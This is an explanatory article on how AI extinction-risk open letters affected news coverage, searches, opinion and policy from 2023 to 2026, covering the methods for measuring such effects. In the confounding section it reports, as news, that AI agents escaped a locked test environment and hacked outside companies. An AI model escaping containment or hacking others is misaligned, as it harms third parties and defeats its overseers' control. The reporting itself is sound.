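# Measured effects of AI extinction-risk statements on opinion and policy

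## The statements and what would count as an effect

An extinction-risk statement is a public text in which many experts or notable people warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or escape human control. Individual researchers had voiced that worry for years. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, more than a thousand people signed an open letter on the subject in a day, and other collective warnings followed.

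The organisers wanted to change press coverage, public belief, support for regulation and government decisions. People still disagree about whether the statements did so, drew concern away from AI's current harms, or merely accompanied alarm that AI progress would have caused anyway. The disagreement is hard to settle because the statements came out during a rush of other AI news, which alone could have caused a later shift in opinion.

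### Five statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, organised the earliest of the five statements. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, asked every AI lab to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the first day of coverage, and the institute's count later reached 31,810.

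The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the CAIS statement of 30 May 2023. The statement's single 22-word sentence, printed in full in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They requested no particular policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message.

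On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI led the campaign. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to permit anywhere, and to enforce them. They leave the choice of red lines to later negotiation. The text lists loss of control alongside disinformation and mass unemployment, so it is only partly an extinction-risk statement. About 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the list later grew to more than 300, along with more than 90 organisations.

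The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement had over 15,000 signatures that day and almost 65,000 by the time the institute sent its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* soon afterwards. Later counts differ. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site has shown 134,015.

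Employees of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, published the fifth statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) put the number of signatories on the first day at 1,134. A week later the list had passed 1,300. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* noted. The employees asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

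None of these totals measures an effect, and they are hard to compare. Members of the public could sign the pause letter on a web page. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and the July 2026 letter was for lab employees.

### The calendar of 2023

Any test of the pause letter's effect has to correct the letter's date first. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and Reuters repeated that date on 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, but the public seems to have first seen it a week later, on 29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted a link to it on a forum at 04:04 that day, in *FLI open letter*. That evening a Time article described the letter as "published today", and on 30 March Mathews (2023) wrote "published yesterday" in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*. An embargo probably explains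 the gap. The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the embargoed text on social media too early, but did not say when.

The first day of wide coverage is in every case a safer marker than the printed date. The letter's printed date is seven days too early, so a researcher who relied on it would classify a poll taken between 23 and 27 March as "after" the letter when it belongs to the period before. The same website lists the Statement on Superintelligence under 22 September 2025, which is a month too early and, by coincidence, the day of the red-lines call. It also dates the press release that launched that statement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), five months too late.

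With the pause letter at 29 March, the events around the two statements of 2023 line up as follows.

| Date | Event | Distance from a statement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 119 days before the pause letter |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 | 15 days before the pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter reaches the press | |
| 29 March 2023, evening | Time publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's article | Same day as the pause letter |
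| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton makes his departure from Google public | 29 days before the CAIS statement |
| First half of May 2023 | Heads of three AI labs meet President Biden and Vice President Harris | Two to four weeks before the CAIS statement |
| 16 May 2023 | A Senate subcommittee questions Sam Altman of OpenAI | 14 days before the CAIS statement |
| Week of 22 May 2023 | OpenAI executives propose an international AI safety agency | About a week before the CAIS statement |
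| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement | 62 days after the pause letter |

Willison (2023) records OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement with its date, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the official record of the hearing. The other two events involve people close to the statements. Yudkowsky, a veteran AI-risk researcher who had declined to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

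These events are connected to the statements as well as close to them in time. Yudkowsky was replying to the pause letter, so his article could fairly count as part of the letter's effect. Hinton, by contrast, was among the first people to see the CAIS sentence, and the worry that led him to sign it had already led him to leave Google. His resignation would have made the news even if the Center for AI Safety had never published the statement. People who learned of the CAIS statement from the press also read about other events alongside it. Roose's report covered the White House meeting, the Senate testimony, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation in the same article.

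### Effects, rival causes and the evidence for each

The effect of a statement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the statement had not been published (the counterfactual). For the CAIS statement, one counterfactual is the share of Americans who would have feared extinction from AI in June 2023 without it. No one can observe that share, so each method described below uses a substitute for it. The methods differ in how good the substitute is and which part of the effect it captures.

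Confounding occurs when another cause acts at the same time and produces a change that looks like the statement's effect. GPT-4 could have frightened people in late March 2023 even without a letter. The summer of 2026 is an even stronger example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists events that preceded the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July, one week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the breach appeared to have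 caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. If Americans worried more about AI in August than in March, at least three events other than the letter could have caused the increase.

An effect could also be a change in belief or in salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. The two can change separately. A voter may agree that AI could end humanity and still name prices and health care when a pollster asks what the country's biggest problems are. A statement could persuade millions of people without changing salience, or raise the salience of a danger they already half believed in without changing their belief. Support for a policy is a further step, and a government's decision is another after that.

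Pollsters can catch a statement's public impact with a before-and-after comparison, in which they put the same question to similar samples on either side of the event. Asking Americans about extinction risk in the last week of May 2023 and again in the first week of June would be an example. What they obtain is a sum:

observed change = effect of the statement + effect of everything else in the interval + sampling error

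Shortening the interval shrinks the second term, because fewer rival events fit inside it, but it doesn't reduce the third. With two polls of 1,000 people each and opinion near an even split, chance alone will produce differences of up to about 4.4 percentage points in 95 comparisons out of 100, so smaller shifts tend to be hard to distinguish from chance. A short interval can also miss an effect that builds slowly through repeated coverage. The first poll also has to be taken before the event. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, a concern that existed before the statement. Hardin reported a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement, but that poll is also a baseline at best, because its respondents answered before the launch.

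A survey experiment rules out rival events as an explanation. Researchers show respondents different texts at random, for instance the CAIS sentence to one half and a neutral paragraph about AI to the other, and then ask both halves how likely extinction is. Both groups have lived through the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the same news, so apart from chance any difference between their answers comes from the text. But the experiment leaves out the public event around the text. Respondents are given the sentence to read and answer minutes later, before the impression can fade or a critic can reply. No television programme repeats the warning to them and no politician reacts to it. Some of the neutral group will also have already come across the CAIS statement in ordinary life, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the text look weaker than it was when it was new.

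An experiment and a poll can give different results and both be right. Suppose one adult in five notices a statement, and concern rises by ten points among those who do. In an experiment where everyone reads the text, concern would rise by the full ten points. Nationally it would rise by two, which a pair of ordinary polls would probably miss. A flat poll is therefore weak evidence that a warning fails to persuade. Similarly, a strong experimental result does little to show that the warning changed national opinion.

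In a pre-post study, researchers question the same people before and after they read or watch something. For example, a lecturer might ask students for their estimate of extinction risk, hand out the pause letter, and ask again. Because researchers compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, they avoid the differences between samples that trouble pollsters and can see who changed their answer and by how much. However, many such studies lack a control group that reads something else. Students who get the same question twice with a warning in between can guess which answer the lecturer expects, and the repetition may itself make them think again. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate these influences from the letter's.

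Surveys cannot explain a government decision, which happens once and has no random sample. Researchers instead use process tracing, which means judging whether one event caused a decision from the decision's timing, its content and the testimony of those who took it. The CAIS statement cannot have caused a decision taken before 30 May 2023, but a later date is only weak evidence that it did. Content is stronger evidence when the demand was unusual. If a government had ordered a six-month halt to training above the level of GPT-4, the pause letter would have been the obvious source. A new AI regulator would be much weaker evidence of the letter's influence, because many people besides its signatories wanted one. Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported government licences for large AI models that same spring. The CAIS statement is even harder to trace because it contains no demand that a government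 could copy. The only sign of its influence would be its wording, especially the ranking of AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Testimony needs the most care. Organisers like to claim credit. By 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter reached the press, the Future of Life Institute was already writing that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used it to press member states on AI ethics. Politicians may cite eminent signatories to support something they had already decided to do. Testimony is most useful when decision-makers explain what changed their minds, but even then the statement may be only one of several causes. When the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" on 4 August 2026, he mentioned the warnings of the people building AI, but said that recent escapes and hacks by AI models made the need for mandatory rules clear (Gottheimer,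 2026, *STATEMENT*). By his own account, the letter gave him something to support, but much of his reason for supporting it came from the incidents.

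## Three views of what the statements achieved

Organisers and signatories say the statements changed the agenda by making extinction from AI a respectable subject and giving officials a text to cite. Sceptics think the statements added little to the alarm over ChatGPT, and many researchers who study bias and surveillance think the statements did harm.

### A subject officials could raise

No lab paused after the pause letter. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, said six months later that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his key goal was "to legitimize this, to make people feel safe having the conversation". He said many people were already anxious about the pace of AI but kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. After the letter, senators held hearings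 and politicians felt comfortable asking about the danger.

On this view, the letter made it more acceptable to voice worry about AI. It could have worked this way without changing anyone's mind, as long as people who were already worried began to say so.

The Center for AI Safety claimed much the same for its own statement. In *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, the center wrote that the statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window of acceptable public discourse" and had significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the United States and Britain. The Overton window is the range of positions that a politician can safely hold at a given time. The statement is also easy to quote because it is a single sentence, and the president of the European Commission read all of it in her annual address that September.

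Signatories remember 2023 in similar terms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed both of that year's statements, saw a "groundswell of alarm" and governments open to dialogue. His remarks appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), alongside those of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell had once imagined aliens emailing humanity to announce their arrival and getting an out-of-office reply. After the pause letter, he wrote, humanity came back to the office and read the email. Olle Häggström, another signatory, told Analytics India Magazine that "we put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda". Geoffrey Hinton, looking back over several years, said the biggest change is that there are now "people who are hard to dismiss who are saying this stuff is dangerous".

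Much of their evidence shows only that events came after the letter. The institute listed hearings in Congress, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law as having happened "since then". Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, added President Biden's executive order, the British safety summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. But the European Commission had proposed that act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. Tegmark also described his goal after he knew the outcome, which makes it easier to say the goal was met. In *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Axios credited the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Axios also reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had reframed his aim from a six-month pause to "slowing down" AI through the British summit.

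In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, which was close to what the pause letter had asked. Marcus had signed the letter, but in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* he suggested other reasons for OpenAI's position. He guessed that early tests had disappointed the company and that a full training run would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He gave the letter "some credit" for the new attention to AI policy but claimed no more definite effect.

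### Alarm that was already there

Tegmark's account includes the sceptics' main premise, that anxiety was already pent up in March 2023. If so, the statements did not create it. The Center for AI Safety itself said that its statement "affirms growing public sentiment". Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported the pause letter, was astonished to learn from later surveys how worried people were and how much regulation they wanted. But surveys can reveal existing concern, and hundreds of millions of people would have noticed ChatGPT without a letter.

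The sceptics also doubt that the statements led to any lasting demand for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this argument in most detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though they accept that AI could cause human extinction and want voters to press governments to act. They regard the CAIS statement as the most successful warning so far at catching public attention, but find little strong evidence in search data or polls that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. About 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. In a June 2025 survey of roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

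Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three ideas from psychology:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, someone who has just thought about dying clings harder to an existing outlook and plays down or rejects the message. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch the eye and be quickly dismissed.
- People underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. The argument for urgency often turns on AI that speeds up its own development, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. Readers who picture steady progress will find a short timetable unrealistic.
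- People engage more easily with what they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The nearest reference points are films like *The Terminator*, which make it look like a Hollywood plot.

They did not test any of these mechanisms on warnings about AI, and they acknowledge inferring all three from research on other subjects. Their October 2025 survey measured preference by asking 1,063 Americans which messages would be most likely to make them act, and extinction came last of six themes. That result is compatible with all three explanations, and also with the simpler one that people think extinction is unlikely.

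Trippenbach and colleagues give examples that count against the avoidance of death as the main cause. They describe intense public interest in teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, which would be surprising if people mainly avoided the subject of death. The self-reference effect explains that interest better, since any parent can imagine such a case. It also fits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that its audience knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The self-reference effect therefore seems the strongest of the three explanations, though it is still a guess that engaging with a message leads people to demand a law.

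In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. It drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, saw no obvious difference in the argument and credited the timing for the larger audience. Opposition to data centres had become a majority position that spring, so Coxon was addressing people who were already angry with the industry. There was no such backlash when Hinton left Google in 2023.

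If the reception of a warning depends that much on the public mood, its wording and signatories may matter less than organisers think. But Coxon's audience also makes it harder to argue that people turn away from talk of extinction. Views are a crude measure, though, and viewing something takes much less commitment than voting or calling Congress. Lichtenberg's comparison also can't rule out that three years of earlier warnings helped prepare that audience.

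### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, a month after the CAIS statement, *Nature* ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The philosopher Huw Price quotes its main charges in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

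Several prominent critics of the industry put forward this distraction hypothesis that year. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained that a science-fiction narrative distracts from areas where people could start work today. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that calling existing harms less important than hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

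Some critics objected to the CAIS statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They noted that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Janet Haven told a Senate forum that earlier politicians had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, and that no equivalent evidence justified giving AI's existential threat lawmakers' "undivided attention". The Center for AI Safety had not asked for undivided attention, however, and its press release described the harms people already suffer from AI as crucial to address.

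Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema, explained how the distraction would come about. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders can take up only some problems. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to concentrate on one subject. Regulators who focus on superintelligence may write rules that do not suit other harms, or even hinder efforts to address them. Limits on the open release of models, for example, might keep a dangerous system out of circulation but make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

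Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising extinction risk may weaken work on known harms, while addressing those harms does not weaken protection against extinction. They expect a dangerous superintelligence to need things that do not yet exist, such as a fully automated economy or control of weapons, and believe people could intervene at each step towards them.

The argument is weakest where it infers that, because attention is finite, present harms will get less of it. New attention to extinction could instead be drawn from subjects unrelated to AI, or could lead people to AI's other harms. Richards and colleagues partly concede this by granting that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire. They give examples of rules that might conflict but no measurements of attention or money. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio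 Gilardi later tested the hypothesis in survey experiments.

Price answered Nature twice. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and pointed to links between the two worries. For instance, algorithms that addict people to their devices may worsen mental health and leave society less able to deal with any other threat. In his later article, Price argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he took that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore carries a heavy burden of proof, which Price thought Nature's editors could not possibly have met.

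Richards and colleagues compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss, however improbable, outweighs everything else. Price responds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good argument against dismissing the danger, but it does not settle whether warnings draw effort away from other problems. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends only that people plan for both kinds of risk together. Anyone who thinks extinction is as remote as Richards and colleagues do will regard any diversion of effort as a loss, while someone who shares Price's reading of the experts may think it overdue. Surveys can show whether concern shifted, but they cannot resolve this disagreement.

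People who want less regulation have also used the word "distraction", which is hard to reconcile with Nature's suggestion that doomsday talk serves the industry. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Two years later, after a disappointing launch for OpenAI's GPT-5, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful". The investor Reid Hoffman had a different objection to the pause letter, telling Axios that its authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need.

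### Where the views overlap and where they part

Officials can act on an issue even when the public isn't pressing them to. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy. A one-sentence statement signed by famous scientists might work well in those conditions, because it only has to reach a few ministers and advisers. Trippenbach and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that without public pressure the industry's lobbyists will usually win.

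American politics since 2023 fits both accounts. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, credits people who warn of extinction with helping to shape the Biden administration's AI policy. By late 2025 they were on the defensive, and Trump's advisers were dismissing their case. Few voters were demanding the earlier policy, so a new administration could abandon it with little political risk.

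The statements could likewise have distracted officials but not voters. A summit has time for a limited number of sessions, whereas a person answering a survey can worry about both extinction and surveillance. The only contradiction is to claim that the statements distracted a group without influencing it.

The disagreement involves four questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence. A rise in attention does little to distinguish between the views, since even the sceptics can accept a brief spike. Opinion polls are poorly suited to testing Tegmark's account, because nobody risks ridicule by answering one, and people who had only been afraid to speak would give the same answer before and after the letter. The distraction hypothesis is the easiest to refute, because it is true only if concern about present harms is lower than it would have been without the statements.

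| Question | If the statements changed the agenda | If they added little | If they distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did attention rise? | Coverage and searches jump when a statement appears, and extinction stays in the news | Interest follows new AI systems and incidents, with at most a short spike for a statement | Extinction gains coverage and present harms lose it |
| Did opinion move? | More people voice concern, though private belief may barely change | Concern continues on its earlier path, and AI stays low among voters' priorities | Concern about extinction rises while concern about bias, jobs or surveillance falls |
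| Do warnings persuade? | Readers take the risk more seriously and find it easier to support action | Readers barely change their views, or agree and do nothing | Readers worry more about extinction and less about present harms |
| Did governments act because of them? | Officials cite the statements and take up extinction risk when they otherwise would not have | Officials cite the statements in support of plans they already had | Laws, money and meetings go to extinction risk at the expense of present harms |

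## News coverage and searches around the statements

News coverage of AI was already rising sharply before the pause letter came out. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Technology companies also kept making news, with Microsoft relaunching its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology in February and Google opening its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March. Coverage would therefore have been much higher in April than in January even without the letter.

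### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. At 15 of the 18 sites, at least half of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT.

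They also used software to tag each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it describes. A sentence containing "warn", for example, usually gets the tag for a warning. Warnings roughly tripled as a share of all tags after ChatGPT's release, and the share of articles with at least one tag related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. That works out to about 50 such articles a month before the release and about 377 afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, there would still have been about 317, so more than four-fifths of the increase came from the overall growth in AI coverage.

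The statements could account for some of the remaining fifth. The study's data end on 31 May 2023, so its "after ChatGPT" half includes the two months after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the first two days of the CAIS statement. Ryazanov and colleagues compare only the two halves, and they do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. When they read 400 of the danger sentences themselves, they found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier ones and two-thirds of the later ones. Much of that shift came from specific abuses such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats, which would probably include warnings about humanity's future, roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

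Extinction risk gets less news coverage than complaints about it suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks made up 6.7 percent of coverage of AI's harms in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe. In North America, societal risks made up 50.9 percent and legal and rights-related risks 32.9 percent, though some articles fell under several headings. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks multiplied in the Swedish press after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks rose more modestly. Most of the Swedish articles made no central argument about risk.

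In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich reports a search of the Nexis newspaper database on 8 June 2023, nine days after the CAIS statement. She found just over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", about 200 of them in British newspapers. The 18 sites in the ChatGPT study were publishing that many articles about AI every two and a half months. Her search probably missed many relevant articles, since the CAIS statement uses the word "extinction" rather than "existential risk". She also found a clear rise in articles from about 2017, when Elon Musk and others were already warning about AI.

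The Conversation reported that in 2023, for the first time, more newspaper articles containing the word "apocalypse" touched on AI than on nuclear concerns. AI had become a leading example of how the world might end, though this remained a small part of news coverage of AI. These figures all cover months or years, so extinction could still have dominated the news for a few days around each statement.

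### Why daily counts help

Suppose that coverage of extinction runs at ten times its usual level for one day and then drops back. The average for a 30-day month rises by only 30 percent, which would have been easy to miss in the spring of 2023. With daily counts, a researcher can use the weeks before a statement to work out how many articles to expect on the day, and subtract:

extra coverage = articles published that day − articles expected from the preceding weeks

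Pollsters usually have only one survey on either side of a statement, which is too few to tell a jump from a trend. Dozens of daily counts of news coverage show how fast it was already growing and how much it normally varies from day to day. They also help separate a statement's effect from those of other events, which should show up around their own dates. GPT-4 should have produced a peak in mid-March, two weeks before the pause letter, and a jump on 30 May could hardly be due to a resignation on 1 May.

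The baseline still needs care because newspapers publish less at weekends and on holidays. The CAIS statement came out on the Tuesday after Memorial Day, a US public holiday, so comparing that Tuesday with the Monday would exaggerate the jump. Earlier Tuesdays would be a fairer comparison. The pause letter's effect is harder to measure because Yudkowsky's article in Time appeared on the day the letter reached the press. Daily totals cannot separate the coverage each prompted, so someone would have to read the articles to tell.

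GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, makes such counts possible. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used it to gather 921,057 links to AI articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, or about 890 a day. Limiting these to a vetted list of outlets, to exclude aggregators and press-release distributors, left 178,172 links, or about 172 a day. A few hundred reports of a statement would stand out in this smaller set but barely show in the full one. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the full text of only 31,252 articles, partly because of paywalls. They used these to compare countries and political leanings, and did not track coverage in the days around the letters.

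NewsWhip is a company that measures how people react to articles on social media. Its review, *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023* (Corzo, 2023), counted more than 17 million engagements with AI articles in the first five months of the year, compared with 15.8 million in all of 2022. The biggest spike came from Hinton's departure from Google, and the New York Times report of it drew over 88,000 engagements, more than any other article about AI so far that year. Corzo does not mention the pause letter among the stories that drew public interest, although she devotes a section to Elon Musk, its best-known signatory. The review came out on 1 June, so it covers at most two days of reaction to the CAIS statement.

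The best testimony about coverage on those two days comes from a media reporter's complaint. In *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction*, published by CNN on 31 May, Darcy (2023) wrote that news organisations had treated the CAIS statement as just another headline, and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. This is one reporter's impression, but it fits the engagement figures. The statement was reported almost everywhere but did not displace other news.

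### What people searched for

Searching Google for a topic takes a little more initiative than seeing a headline about it. Google Trends publishes search data for periods as short as a day, but it does not give the number of searches. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the result so that the highest point on the chart equals 100. To get a sense of scale, Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared searches for ChatGPT with searches for Taylor Swift and found that ChatGPT was more popular by February 2023.

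A comparison like Stewart's can also hide changes in a rarely searched term. If "ChatGPT" peaks at 100 and "AI extinction" peaks at a thousandth of that, the second line never rises above 0.1. Searches for "AI extinction" could grow tenfold and still only reach 1, so the line would look flat on the chart.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer search data as evidence against extinction messaging. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the British safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. The second finding is stronger because searches did rise when a story moved people, so the measure could register a change, and the statements had not produced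 one of similar size.

The low figures for "AI extinction" are good evidence that few people searched for the subject by that name. But people who had just heard about the CAIS statement might have searched for "Hinton" or "AI letter" instead, and searches for "AI extinction" could have risen sharply from an even lower level.

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, used Google data in late 2023 and described the same spring very differently, as a time when interest in extinction from AI "increased rapidly". He standardised each term, measuring it against its own average and usual variation, so a burst of searches shows up even when the total is small. Both descriptions can be true, because more people than usual looked up extinction that spring, but they were still a tiny fraction of the people looking up ChatGPT. Grunewald found that by the autumn, interest in extinction risk and in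 the people who warn of it was falling back towards its average.

Researchers have not shown that searches track what the public knows or thinks about AI. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined monthly US searches for 20 AI-related terms into a single index and compared it with Pew Research Center surveys that asked people whether they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it rests on only three points in time. Three pairs of random numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, more than half the time. More usefully, a single common factor accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation across all 20 terms. Searches about AI therefore tend to rise and fall together, and anyone studying one term has to allow for the rest.

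Google Trends data can also jump for no apparent reason. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks, and dropped back to their earlier path on 2 August. No extinction-risk statement came out on either date. Public interest rarely falls that suddenly, so automated queries or a change in Google's method seem more likely explanations, but nobody has established the cause. A warning published on 5 June would have appeared to cause the rise.

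Views of Wikipedia articles avoid some of these problems. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names language models recognise, uses them because Wikipedia archives actual daily numbers that other researchers can check. It also measures how long attention lasts by dividing an article's total views over a year by its views on the busiest day. An article with 400,000 views in the year and 100,000 on its busiest day has an effective duration of four days. The same calculation for the pages on the pause letter and the CAIS statement would estimate how fast attention to each one faded. It could miss some of that attention, since readers curious about the CAIS statement may have gone to Hinton's page or to the general article on AI risk.

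### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Grunewald's main purpose was to test the distraction hypothesis. He disclosed that he stands closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. His difficulty was that ChatGPT made people search for everything to do with AI at once, so a plain comparison of two search terms would find them rising together even if one was holding the other back. He therefore assumed a causal model, which amounts to two equations:

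interest in extinction = *a* × general interest in AI + other causes

interest in a present harm = *b* × interest in extinction + *c* × general interest in AI + other causes

The key number is *b*, which is negative if people search less for, say, algorithmic bias when they search more for extinction and their general interest in AI is unchanged. In that case, extinction appears to be a distraction. The estimate is valid only if the "other causes" in the two equations are unrelated.

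Grunewald used data from January 2022 onwards to estimate *b* for 14 search subjects: four topics, five critics of the AI industry and five organisations. The table shows six of them. The estimates are in standard deviations, and an increase of 0.3 would move a term from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. The last column compares the months after the spring of 2023 with the months between ChatGPT's launch and that spring.

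| Search subject | Estimated effect of interest in extinction (95% interval) | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, linguist and critic of AI companies | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) | −0.1 |
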